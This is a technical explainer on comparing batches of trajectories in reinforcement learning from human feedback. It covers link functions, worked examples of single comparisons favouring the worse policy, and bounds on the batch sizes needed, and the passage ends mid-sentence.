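# Comparing batches of trajectories instead of single trajectories in reinforcement learning from human feedback

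## What is a batch comparison in learning from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Usually a judge looks at two samples of behaviour, such as two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. In a batch comparison, the judge looks at two sets of samples and says which set is better on average. The judge may be a person, a program that stands in for a person, or another AI model.

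### Trajectories, returns and policies

When a robot delivers a parcel across a town, its trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states it passes through and actions it takes from depot to doorstep. The return r(τ) is the total reward of that trajectory, here a score from 0 to 10 for how promptly the parcel arrived and in what condition, so the largest possible return, B, is 10. In textbook problems the return is a sum of rewards for the individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024), which introduced batch comparisons in their present form, allows the return to be any function of the whole trajectory. For a chatbot, the prompt is the starting state and one complete response is the trajectory.

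A policy, π, is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. One policy can produce very different trajectories, because the rule itself may involve chance and because the surroundings vary. The value of a policy is its expected return:

V(π) = E[r(τ)], where τ is a trajectory that π produces.

Suppose the robot has two policies. The park policy takes a short cut through a park. Half the time the path is clear and the return is 9, and half the time a crowd blocks it and the return is 2, so the policy's value is 5.5. The road policy stays on the road, where the return is equally likely to be 5 or 4, depending on the traffic lights, so its value is 4.5. The park policy is better by a value gap, Δ, of 1, but nobody could tell this from watching one delivery under each policy.

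### The usual pipeline

In RLHF nobody observes these numbers, so training uses preferences instead. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first pre-train a policy, such as a language model. They then collect pairs of trajectories, ask a judge which one in each pair is better (a single comparison), and use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the return of any trajectory. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return.

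Labellers can give more detail than a plain choice. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes early language-model work in which labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. The developers reduced each mark to a binary signal before training the reward model. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

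Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how hidden returns give rise to visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₀) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γx)).

The link function σ turns a difference in return into a probability of being preferred. The constant γ measures the judge's expertise. With γ = 1, a judge picks either of two equally good deliveries with probability 0.5. If one delivery's return is higher by 1, the judge picks it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 4, with probability 0.98. Developers look for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every return would leave the fit unchanged.

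The logistic curve is one choice among several. Zhang and Ying trace these curves to random utility theory, in which each person's liking for an option is the sum of a shared part and a private, random part, and each person picks the option with the larger sum. If the private part follows a normal distribution, the result is the probit model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If it follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Theoretical work on preferences often assumes only that σ rises with the difference in return and that σ(0) = 1/2, and sometimes also that the two options are interchangeable, so that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

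Batch comparisons came from an attempt to avoid using a reward model. Zhang and colleagues argue that reward models overfit the comparisons they are trained on and predict badly for behaviour unlike anything in those comparisons. Without a reward model, the learning algorithm has to determine which policy is better directly from the preferences, and a preference between two single trajectories is not enough to tell.

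### The formal definition

A batch comparison puts M trajectories on each side. Let D₁ be a set of M trajectories from one policy and D₀ a set of M trajectories from another, and write r̄(D) for the average return of a set:

r̄(D) = (r(τ₁) + … + r(τ_M)) / M.

The judge sees both sets and returns one bit, 1 for D₁ or 0 for D₀. In the general form that Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, give,

P(the judge prefers D₁ to D₀) = σ(r̄(D₁) − r̄(D₀)).

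When each set contains one trajectory (M = 1), this is an ordinary single comparison. As M grows, the average return of each set approaches the value of the policy that generated it, so a preference between the sets comes closer to a preference between the policies. The answer doesn't show how large the difference was or which trajectories decided it. The 2024 definition is slightly looser because it allows sets of different sizes and partial trajectories, which begin midway through an episode.

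Two link functions matter most in what follows. Zhang and colleagues build their algorithm on an error-free judge, whose link function is a step: the set with the higher average return wins with certainty, however small the difference. The logistic judge makes mistakes, and makes more of them when the averages are close:

P(the judge prefers D₁ to D₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̄(D₁) − r̄(D₀)])).

The 2024 paper prints this formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the better set less likely to win than the worse one. The error doesn't affect the paper's analysis, which uses the step function instead. As γ grows, the logistic curve approaches that step function, so the logistic judge becomes error-free in the limit.

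For example, the robot makes two deliveries under each policy. P1 goes through a clear park (return 9) and P2 meets the crowd there (return 2), while R1 and R2 go by road (returns 5 and 4). The average return is 5.5 for the park set and 4.5 for the road set. An error-free judge therefore prefers the park set, and a logistic judge with γ = 1 prefers it with probability 0.73.

"Error-free" means only that the judge correctly evaluates the trajectories being compared. If both park deliveries had met a crowd, the same judge would have correctly preferred the road set, because that set would have been better. If the deliveries in each set are chosen at random, an error-free judge prefers the park policy's set half the time when M = 1 and three quarters of the time when M = 2.

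The formula also makes the strong assumption that judges can average a batch in their heads without adding any error. The link function is the same at every batch size, so under this model a judge comparing two batches of fifty deliveries detects a difference of 1 in the averages as reliably as a judge comparing two single deliveries.

### Three queries that resemble it

The word "batch" is common in machine learning, and several ways of collecting preferences use many trajectories at once without comparing batches. The table applies each of them to the same four deliveries, with a judge that makes no errors.

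| Query | What the judge compares | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batch comparison, M = 2 | {P1, P2} with {R1, R2} | the park set |
| Two single comparisons sent out together | P1 with R1; P2 with R2 | P1; R2 |
| Ranking of four trajectories | each with every other | P1, R1, R2, P2 |
| Three judges on one pair | P2 with R1, three times | R1, R1, R1 |

A batch comparison gives one label to a pair of trajectory groups, so it differs from sending out many single comparisons at once. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect batches of trajectory pairs, select the most informative pairs, and have judges label them in parallel. Each pair still gets its own label, and the labels are used to train a reward model. "Batch" in that paper refers to the number of queries, N, whereas M is the number of trajectories on each side of one query.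 A hundred trajectories make fifty single comparisons, which yield fifty bits, or ten batch comparisons with M = 5, which yield ten.

Counting the votes from single comparisons can also give a different answer from the batch comparison. In the table, the two single comparisons split one to one, while the batch comparison favours the park. The difference is less stark with a logistic judge. The park delivery wins the two pairs with probabilities 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55, but wins the batch comparison with probability 0.73. The results differ because the batch comparison averages before applying the link function, while the single comparisons apply it to each pair before the probabilities are averaged.

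A ranking provides more bits of information than a batch comparison, but it doesn't show how much better one trajectory is than another. If the clear run through the park had earned 6 instead of 9, the ranking would still be P1, R1, R2, P2. But the park average would drop from 5.5 to 4, below the road's 4.5, so the batch comparison would favor the road instead of the park. The order of these four trajectories is therefore not enough to determine which set has the higher mean.

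Asking several judges about one pair removes a different kind of noise. Zhang and Ying do this in their 2024 algorithm, where M, confusingly, is the number of human evaluators for each pair. They estimate the probability of preference from the share of evaluators who prefer one trajectory, then apply the inverse of the link function to recover the difference in return. If many logistic judges compared P2 with R1, about 5 per cent would choose P2, which corresponds to a difference of −3. That figure is correct for this pair, but adding judges would not reveal that the park is often clear. The algorithm therefore also samples many pairs and averages the recovered differences. Recovering them requires knowing the link function.

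### Where the idea comes from

Researchers evaluated policies on samples of their runs long before they showed a judge batches of trajectories. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2009), argued that uncertainty in reinforcement learning makes it necessary to evaluate a policy on several runs, and adjusted the number of runs for each policy as results accumulated. Their rewards were numerical, so a computer could average them.

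Learning from preferences began with work on robots whose designers could not specify a reward. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrates a new policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and an algorithm learns from the rankings to estimate how good any policy is. The policies were deterministic, and one demonstration represented each. The follow-up, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), asked the expert in each round only whether the new trajectory was better than the best so far. The algorithm learned a utility for trajectories and then, without the expert, accounted for chance by computing the expected utility over the trajectories a policy might produce.

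The closest precursor to batch comparison is the method in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues. They drew n trajectories from each of two policies, compared every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, and calculated the share of the n² comparisons that each policy won. They defined the better policy as the one whose trajectories win more often, and noted that this goal coincides with maximizing expected return in some cases but not in others. On the robot's four deliveries, their rule gives a tie because P1 beats both road deliveries and P2 loses to both.

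They avoided averages because one of their test problems was choosing drug doses in simulated cancer treatment, where an average return would require assigning a number to a patient's death. An earlier simulation had used −60, and they regarded such figures as arbitrary. Instead, they ranked any course of treatment that the patient survived above any that the patient did not, and left two fatal courses unranked. With a batch comparison, however, a judge who must say which of two groups of patients did better on average has to weigh a death in one group against larger tumours in the other. Batch comparisons therefore assume, as the definition of policy value already does, that it makes sense to average returns.

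Zhang and colleagues use batch comparisons, in which the judge directly assesses the average over each batch of trajectories. In earlier methods, the judge assessed individual trajectories and the algorithm averaged those judgements.

### Two claims about batches

Zhang and colleagues defend comparing batches with two claims. One is that batches are necessary, because a preference between single trajectories may disagree with expected return, so a method that learns directly from such preferences can settle on the worse policy. They support this with a small worked example and a theorem. Their argument covers learning without a reward model and does not by itself show that methods that fit a reward model also need batches.

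The paper also claims that as long as batches are not "unbearably large", judging them "should not be essentially harder" than judging single trajectories. In its examples, an evaluator reads several responses from each of two language models and decides which model is better on average, or watches several drone flights under each policy and weighs success rate and stability. The paper adds that the task may be easier when all the trajectories start from the same state. It does not test this conjecture with human judges, and its experiments use a small simulated problem. A year later, Zhang and Ying were more cautious, writing that human judges may not aggregate the returns of a large batch accurately and that smaller batches are therefore preferable. A larger M brings the average closer to the policy's value but also gives the judge more to hold in mind.

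## Why can comparing single trajectories favour the worse policy?

A policy with the higher expected return can still lose most comparisons of single trajectories, because each comparison records which trajectory was better but not by how much. Suppose one policy usually does slightly worse than another but occasionally does far better. Its few large wins can raise its average return above the other policy's, but each still counts as only one win when the comparisons are tallied.

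### A risky action and a safe one

Zhang and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. In the first step, the system picks one of two actions. The safe action always gives a return of 1. The risky action gives the largest possible return, B, with probability 1/B, and otherwise a return of 1 − ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. In the second step, the system has no choice to make and collects the return.

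Take B = 10 and ε = 0.5. The risky action then pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 with probability 0.9, so its expected return is

V(risky) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

The safe action's expected return is 1 and the risky action's is 1.45, a value gap of 0.45 in favour of the risky action. An error-free judge who sees one trajectory from each action prefers the risky one when it returns 10, which happens one time in ten. The other nine times, the risky trajectory returns 0.5 and the safe one returns 1, so the judge correctly prefers the safe one. The better action therefore loses 90 per cent of the comparisons.

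The risky action's share of wins can fall as its advantage grows. With B = 100 and the same ε, its lead in expected return rises to 0.495, but it wins only 1 per cent of comparisons. It wins more than half of them only when B is below 2.

Asking the judge more often doesn't help, because each comparison uses fresh trajectories and the one from the safe action is better with probability 0.9 every time. The majority vote gets worse with more queries, because the chance that it favours the risky action falls from 10 per cent with one query to 2.8 per cent with three and 0.03 per cent with eleven. More data gives a more precise estimate of the probability of winning, which is the wrong quantity.

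The risky action is not the Condorcet winner, which is the option that beats every other option with probability above one half. Zhang and colleagues point out that an algorithm that relies on comparisons can identify the best policy only if that policy is the Condorcet winner. They meet this condition by enlarging the batches in each query until the better action wins most comparisons.

### Why a better way of counting is not enough

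With an error-free judge, replacing the crude majority vote with a cleverer analysis of the same answers cannot solve the problem. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves this using only three possible outcomes. The judge always prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. Action a leads to the first or the third outcome with equal probability, and action b always leads to the second.

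If the three returns are 0.5, 0 and −1, action a has an expected return of −0.25 and b is better. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, action a has an expected return of 0.25 and a is better. Every comparison between single trajectories has the same result in both cases, so even an unlimited number of them cannot show which action is better.

A single batch comparison can tell the two cases apart. Suppose a mixed batch contains one trajectory with the first outcome and one with the third, while a uniform batch contains two trajectories with the second outcome. An error-free judge picks the uniform batch if the returns are those of the first case, and the mixed batch if they are those of the second.

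A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does, because anyone who knows the link function can recover the difference in return from how often the judge errs. A reward model can get round the problem this way, but only if the link is known, as Wang and colleagues show. In their second example, the judge prefers the first outcome to the second with probability 0.7, the second to the third with probability 0.8, and the first to the third with probability 0.903. A logistic link explains these probabilities if the returns are 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a piecewise linear link explains them equally well if the returns are 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

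Suppose that a gamble leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39, while the alternative always leads to the second. The gamble's expected return is −0.024 if the link is logistic and 0.005 if it is the other one, so the best choice depends on which link is right. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the gamble worse in both cases.)

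In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) find that preference data can make it impossible to find even an approximately optimal policy, even when the data is infinite, noiseless and collected while the policy is learning. They argue that this mainly affects robust strategies, which they say include most reasoning behaviours, such as backtracking. They think this helps explain why RLHF has been better at teaching models to follow instructions than to reason.

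### How large an advantage can go unnoticed

In the risky-versus-safe problem, the better action loses by a wide margin. Zhang and Ying (2025) built an example with an adjustable advantage to find the point at which single comparisons begin to favour the better policy.

There are three actions. The first always pays 1 and the second always pays 2. The third pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8, so on average it also pays 1. The worse policy, π₀, always takes the first action. The better policy, π₁, takes the second action with probability ε and the third with probability 1 − ε. Its value is

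V(π₁) = 2ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + ε,

which makes the value gap exactly ε.

An error-free judge prefers π₁'s trajectory whenever it pays more than 1. That happens if π₁ takes the second action, or if it takes the third and gets 5:

P(the judge prefers π₁) = ε + 0.2(1 − ε) = 0.2 + 0.8ε.

This exceeds one half only when ε is greater than 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Below that, the judge usually prefers the worse policy's trajectory, even though the better policy's expected return may be more than a third higher.

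For a logistic judge with γ = 1, each possible difference in return has its own probability. The second action beats π₀ by 1, and the judge prefers it with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The third beats π₀ by 4 or loses by 1, with σ(4) = 0.982 and σ(−1) = 0.269. Together these give

P(the judge prefers π₁) = 0.731ε + (0.2 × 0.982 + 0.8 × 0.269)(1 − ε) = 0.412 + 0.320ε.

Setting this equal to one half gives ε = 0.277. If the gap is 0.3, the two judges favour different policies. The error-free judge prefers the better policy's trajectory 44 per cent of the time, and the judge who makes mistakes prefers it 50.7 per cent of the time.

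The distinguishability threshold is the value gap above which a judge's expected preference reliably favours the better policy. It has to hold for every pair of policies in a problem, so a single pair where the judge favours the worse policy sets a lower bound on it. In this example, with one trajectory on each side, the threshold is at least 0.375 for the error-free judge and at least 0.277 for the logistic one.

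### The shape of the link function

The logistic judge does better here because its answer depends partly on the size of the difference. It still picks π₁ about a quarter of the time when π₁ loses by 1, and almost always when π₁ wins by 4. But the logistic curve flattens as differences grow, so large wins still count for too little. A win by 40 is barely more likely to be preferred than a win by 4.

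A linear link has no such flattening. If the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₀ is 1/2 + γ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), then averaging over random trajectories gives

E[1/2 + γ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀))] = 1/2 + γ(V(π₁) − V(π₀)).

With a linear link, the expected preference probability equals the link applied to the difference in the policies' values, so it is above one half whenever π₁ has the higher value. In the three-action example with γ = 0.1, the judge prefers π₁ with probability 0.5 + 0.1ε. This favours the better policy however small ε is, so the distinguishability threshold is zero even with single trajectories.

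This works only if the link is linear over the whole range of possible differences. A probability can't go above 1 or below 0, so a linear link has to level off somewhere. With γ = 0.5 in the same example, a difference of 1 makes the preference certain. The judge then behaves like the error-free one, and the threshold returns to at least 0.375.

Making the link's slope small enough to keep it linear makes each answer less informative. In the risky-versus-safe problem, two returns can differ by as much as 9.5 (10 against 0.5), so γ can be at most about 0.053. A judge with γ = 0.05 prefers the risky action with probability 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.5225. Each answer is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and it takes about 2,000 queries before the expected lead in the vote is twice its standard deviation. Zhang and Ying describe this as a trade-off, in which a steeper link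 lets a majority vote settle sooner but a more linear one makes it more likely to settle on the better policy.

More discerning judges can make matters worse. In the risky-versus-safe problem, a logistic judge with γ = 1 prefers the risky action, which is the better one, only 44 per cent of the time, while a much less discerning judge with γ = 0.2 prefers it 51 per cent of the time. Asking several judges about each pair and taking the majority view, as Zhang and Ying suggest, can have the same effect because it produces a steeper link. If 101 logistic judges voted on every pair in the three-action example, the majority would almost never be wrong about which trajectory was better, but the gap needed to favour the better policy would rise from 0.277 to about 0.375.

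### When single comparisons are enough

The trouble in both examples comes from lopsided returns, with a small chance of a large gain. Zhang and Ying show this by changing the third action so that it pays 2 or nothing with equal probability. Its average is still 1, but an error-free judge now prefers π₁ with probability

ε + 0.5(1 − ε) = 0.5(1 + ε),

which is above one half for every positive ε.

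More generally, the result depends on the difference between the two returns. Suppose this difference is distributed symmetrically around the value gap Δ. Then a difference of Δ + x is always as likely as a difference of Δ − x. If the better policy wins in one case and loses in the other, it wins by more than it loses. Any link function that increases with the difference and treats the two options alike will therefore favour the better policy on average.

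The delivery robot's two policies are of this kind. The park's return minus the road's is 5, 4, −2 or −3 with equal probability, which is symmetric around the mean difference of 1. A logistic judge prefers the park in 54 per cent of random pairings. An error-free judge, whose link function ignores the size of a win, prefers it in exactly half, so this judge's single comparisons fail to detect the park's advantage but do not favour the road.

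Even without symmetry, comparing single trajectories doesn't always favour the worse policy. If the better policy in the three-action example mixed the first two actions, its return would always be 1 or 2. It would never do worse than π₀, so no judge of this kind would favour π₀ on average.

The problem disappears when the policies and the environment are deterministic and every episode begins from the same state. Each policy then produces one trajectory, whose return is the policy's value, so comparing the trajectories is the same as comparing the policies. Zhang and Ying successfully trained simulated running robots by comparing single trajectories. They attribute this partly to the simulator being mostly deterministic and partly to its regular rewards. They also suggest that the policies may have been too far from optimal for the problem to show.

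A deterministic environment helps even if policies are stochastic. Wang and colleagues note that when preferences follow a hidden return and the environment is deterministic, a policy that no other can beat more than half the time also has the optimal expected return. This is because a policy can always produce the best available trajectory, which wins against any other. Before training reaches such a policy, however, comparing single trajectories can still rank two mediocre stochastic policies in the wrong order.

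Comparing single trajectories is also not an error when the goal is to choose the better trajectory. For example, a company choosing between two finished designs needs the better design, no matter what produced it.

### Two responses or two language models

For a chatbot, a policy is a model, and comparing two models means covering all the prompts that users send and all the answers each model might give. A comparison of two responses covers only one prompt and one answer from each model.

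Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. On one, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, which is worth 100 units. On each of the other two, model B's answer is slightly better in spelling or style, which is worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, yet model A is better by about 33 units per prompt on average. This resembles the risky-versus-safe problem, but the variation comes from the prompts, so it would remain even if each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt. Judges usually compare two answers to the same prompt, which prevents either model from gaining an advantage by getting an easier prompt, but doesn't account for more being at stake on some prompts than on others.

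This wouldn't matter if developers could improve the answer to each prompt separately, because they could choose the best answer every time and the resulting model would be best by any measure. In practice a model has limited capacity, and training usually keeps it close to its starting point, so improving the answer to one prompt may worsen the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by following 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on recorded preferences. The overall loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the preferences, went down, but the loss on 27 per cent of the prompts ended higher than it had started.

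They also prove that no algorithm that uses only labels of which response won can always select the best model from a limited set. The proof concerns the information in the labels, so it applies to any training method that uses only these labels.

Like prompts, judges vary. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the goal as the expected reward across the people who give preferences, and points out that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparison data. If nine people find one answer slightly better and a tenth person finds it much worse, that answer wins nine to one even though it may be worse on average.

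### Is winning most comparisons the real goal?

All of this counts as error only if the aim is to maximize expected return. Some researchers reject that aim and try to find the policy that people are most likely to prefer. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had already done so in 2014, and the best-known version for language models is the method that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They define the preference between two policies as an average over single comparisons:

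P(π beats π′) = E[P(a person prefers y to y′, given x)],

where x is a random prompt, y is π's response and y′ is the response of π′. They then look for the policy π that makes the smallest value of P(π beats π′), over all possible rivals π′, as large as possible. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. No rival beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

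One reason for this choice is that a population's preferences may not fit any scale of returns. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people score three responses. The first response gets 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. Two people prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and no reward model can reproduce the cycle, because it gives each response a single number. The Nash solution is to give each response a third of the time. Averaging the scores produces a three-way tie at 5.

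The two goals can differ even when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with returns of 0, log 9 and log 2. If a policy may choose freely, the second response is best by either standard. Now suppose that the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two responses gives an expected return of (log 9)/3 = 0.73, while always giving the third gives log 2 = 0.69. But people prefer the third response to the mixture with probability

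2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99,

just over one half. Zhang and Ying's example works in the same way. A policy that was free to choose would always take the second action, which pays 2 and beats both of the others. The two goals conflict only when the choice is between π₀ and π₁. From this kind of arithmetic, Zhang and Ying conclude that single comparisons mislead, and Munos and colleagues conclude that maximizing reward does.

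In the risky-versus-safe problem, expected return always recommends the risky action. The recommendation from the probability of winning depends on the judge:

| Judge | Comparisons won by the risky action | Higher expected return | More likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 10% | risky | safe |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 44% | risky | safe |
| Logistic, γ = 0.2 | 51% | risky | risky |
| Linear, γ = 0.05 | 52% | risky | risky |

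Zhang and Ying object that policies learned by the Nash approach tend to be pessimistic and far from optimal in expected return, and that nobody has worked out how much return these policies lose. They also argue that real feedback can be misleading or indifferent, so following it without a notion of underlying reward can harm performance. Munos and colleagues would reply that when people disagree, a single reward scale hides the disagreement, and maximizing it can mean serving only one group.

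The choice between the goals depends on whether the sizes of the returns are meaningful. If the returns in the example are money and the system acts a thousand times for the same owner, the risky action earns about 1,450 and the safe one about 1,000, so the owner has no reason to care which wins more often. If each action serves a different person, the risky action leaves nine people in ten slightly worse off and the tenth much better off. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one person's gain can make up for other people's losses, and comparing trajectories cannot answer that question.

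## How many trajectories should each batch hold?

A batch is large enough when random variation in returns is unlikely to make the worse policy look better. With an error-free judge, the better policy has more than an even chance of winning if each batch holds more than 0.69 × B²/Δ² trajectories, where B is the range of returns and Δ is the gap between the two policies' values. That figure covers the worst case, and many problems need far fewer trajectories. If the judge makes mistakes, some comparisons will be wrong however large the batches are.

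### A size that is always enough

Suppose an error-free judge compares M trajectories from the better policy with M from the worse one, where all 2M trajectories are independent and every return lies between 0 and B. Let S be the total return of the better policy's trajectories minus the total return of the worse policy's. The judge can choose wrongly only if S is zero or negative. S averages MΔ, so a wrong choice requires S to fall at least MΔ below its average.

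Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded quantities, limits how often that can happen. If the terms of a sum can vary over ranges of width w₁, w₂ and so on, then

P(the sum falls at least t below its average) ≤ exp(−2t² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)).

Here the sum has 2M terms, each with a range of width B, so the squared widths add up to 2MB². Setting t = MΔ gives

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−2M²Δ² / 2MB²) = exp(−MΔ²/B²).

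This is below one half whenever

M > ln 2 × B²/Δ² ≈ 0.69 × B²/Δ².

Zhang and colleagues prove a result of the same order in their first lemma, with different constants. They pair up the trajectories and apply the inequality to the M differences in return, each of which can lie anywhere between −B and B. This gives the weaker bound exp(−MΔ²/2B²). They require M to be at least 8B²/Δ², which is more than they would need for the choice to be right just over half the time. At that size, their bound on the chance of a wrong choice is e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent.

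Replacing ln 2 with ln(1/δ) guarantees a smaller chance of error, δ. The table gives the resulting batch sizes for returns between 0 and 10.

| Value gap Δ | M for better than even odds | M for 95% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 278 | 1,199 |
| 0.1 | 6,932 | 29,958 |

Raising the chance of a correct comparison from 50 to 95 per cent multiplies the required batch size by a little more than four. But detecting a gap one-tenth the size multiplies it by a hundred, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trajectories.

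### How many the risky action needs

In the risky-versus-safe problem with B = 10 and ε = 0.5, the value gap is 0.45. The formula therefore requires 343 trajectories on each side, but the exact number needed is seven.

The risky action's reward is either 10, which is 9 more than the safe action's, or 0.5, which is 0.5 less. A risky batch with k rewards of 10 therefore wins if 9k > 0.5(M − k), which simplifies to k > M/19. Up to M = 18, one reward of 10 is enough, and the batch contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^M. The table shows the calculated probability that the judge prefers the risky batch.

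| M | Error-free judge | Logistic judge, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.61 |

With an error-free judge, the risky action has a better than even chance of winning whenever M is at least 7. At M = 343, the formula guarantees only a bare majority, but the judge is wrong in about one in a thousand comparisons.

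The formula is so conservative partly because it uses only the range of the returns. It has to cover policies whose returns are 0 half the time and B the other half, the widest spread the range allows. The risky action's returns have a standard deviation of 2.85, while the maximum possible is 5, and the safe action's returns don't vary.

Anyone who knows the spread can use Cantelli's inequality instead. Let v be the variance of the difference between one return from each policy. Then

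P(wrong choice) ≤ v / (v + MΔ²),

which is below one half when M > v/Δ². For the risky action v is 8.12, so 41 trajectories are enough. Even without knowing the spread, the fact that v cannot exceed B²/2 brings the requirement down from 343 to 247. Hoeffding's inequality becomes the better tool when the aim is a very small chance of error, because its bound falls exponentially with M.

A bare majority is a poor target because a majority vote over repeated queries takes a long time to settle when the probability gap is small. The probability gap is how far the better option's chance of being preferred exceeds one half at a given batch size. For the risky action, it is 0.02 at M = 7, 0.15 at M = 10 and 0.35 at M = 18. The expected lead in the vote reaches twice its standard deviation after about 2,100 queries at M = 7, 40 at M = 10 and 5 at M = 18. That is nearly 15,000 trajectories of each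 action at M = 7 and 90 at M = 18.

### When adding trajectories makes the answer worse

In the error-free column, the risky batch's chance of winning falls from 0.85 at M = 18 to 0.61 at M = 20, because one reward of 10 no longer makes up for the nineteen rewards of 0.5 and the batch needs two. The chance then rises to 0.90 at M = 37 and falls to 0.76 at M = 39, when the batch starts to need three.

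Something similar happens with the delivery robot's two policies. If the judge tosses a coin when the averages are equal, the park set wins 75 per cent of the time with two deliveries on each side (M = 2) but only 62 per cent with three (M = 3). One clear run through the park guarantees a win at M = 2, but at M = 3 a park set with only one clear run usually loses or ties.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, remark that for bounded returns, the chance that the better option has the larger total "(approximately)" increases with group size and tends to 1. They use this to argue that when one language model is better than another only on average, labelling a group of its responses as better is correct more often than labelling a single response as better. They are right about the limit, but there are some large exceptions to the increase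 with group size.

Comparing batches can even be less reliable than comparing single trajectories. Suppose one option always returns 10, and the other returns 11 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The second option is better, with an expected return of 10.1. An error-free judge who sees one trajectory from each prefers the second with probability 0.9. At M = 8, however, a single return of 2 leaves the second option with a total of at most 79, below the first option's 80. The judge therefore prefers the second option only if all eight of its trajectories return 11, which has probability 0.43. At M = 17, the judge still prefers it with probability only 0.48.

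This is the risky-versus-safe problem with the skew reversed. The better option has frequent small wins and rare large losses, so single comparisons overstate its advantage. A moderate batch often includes a large loss but too few wins to offset it.

The chance of a correct answer does rise steadily once batches are large enough for their averages to follow a bell curve. It is then roughly

P(correct choice) ≈ Φ(Δ√(M/v)),

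where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. By this formula, a 90 per cent chance of being right takes about 1.6 × v/Δ² trajectories on each side. That comes to about 66 for the risky action and about 1,200 for the option that usually pays 11.

### Choosing a size without knowing the gap

All these formulas depend on Δ, which nobody knows in advance. Knowing how much better one policy is would make the comparison unnecessary. The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that M is large enough. In a problem with many states, their condition depends on the smallest gap between the best action and any other action in any state, so the state with the smallest gap determines the batch size for every state.

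One solution is to choose the smallest gap worth detecting and size the batches for it. If a difference of less than 0.5 on a ten-point scale doesn't matter, 278 trajectories on each side are enough for the judge to favour the better policy whenever the gap is at least 0.5. When the gap is smaller, the judge may favour the worse policy, but choosing that policy lowers expected return by less than 0.5.

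The judge's answers don't reliably reveal that a batch is too small. In the risky-versus-safe problem, single comparisons favour the safe action nine times out of ten, even though the risky action is better. Repeating the question with larger batches can reveal the mistake, because the majority switches to the risky action at M = 7. But if the large payment is 100 and arrives one time in a hundred, the majority doesn't switch until M = 69, so anyone who tested batches only up to 50 would see the same wrong answer at every size. The general formula would require 28,289 trajectories in that case.

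The count also assumes that the trajectories are independent. If the robot makes all its deliveries on one rainy afternoon, the rain affects all of them, and adding more deliveries from that afternoon doesn't average out its effect. Suppose that any two returns in a batch have a correlation of 0.1. A batch of 100 then averages out luck only as well as about nine independent trajectories, and no batch with this correlation, however large, does better than ten.

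Shared luck cancels out of the comparison when it affects both sides equally, as when two chatbots answer the same prompts. This lowers v, so smaller batches are enough.

### The smallest gap a judge can detect

Zhang and Ying instead fix the batch size and bound the distinguishability threshold, the value gap above which the judge reliably prefers the better policy.

Write ς(x) = σ(x) − 1/2 for the strength of the judge's preference when the batch averages differ by x. The threshold at batch size M is the smallest gap such that every pair of policies at least that far apart satisfies

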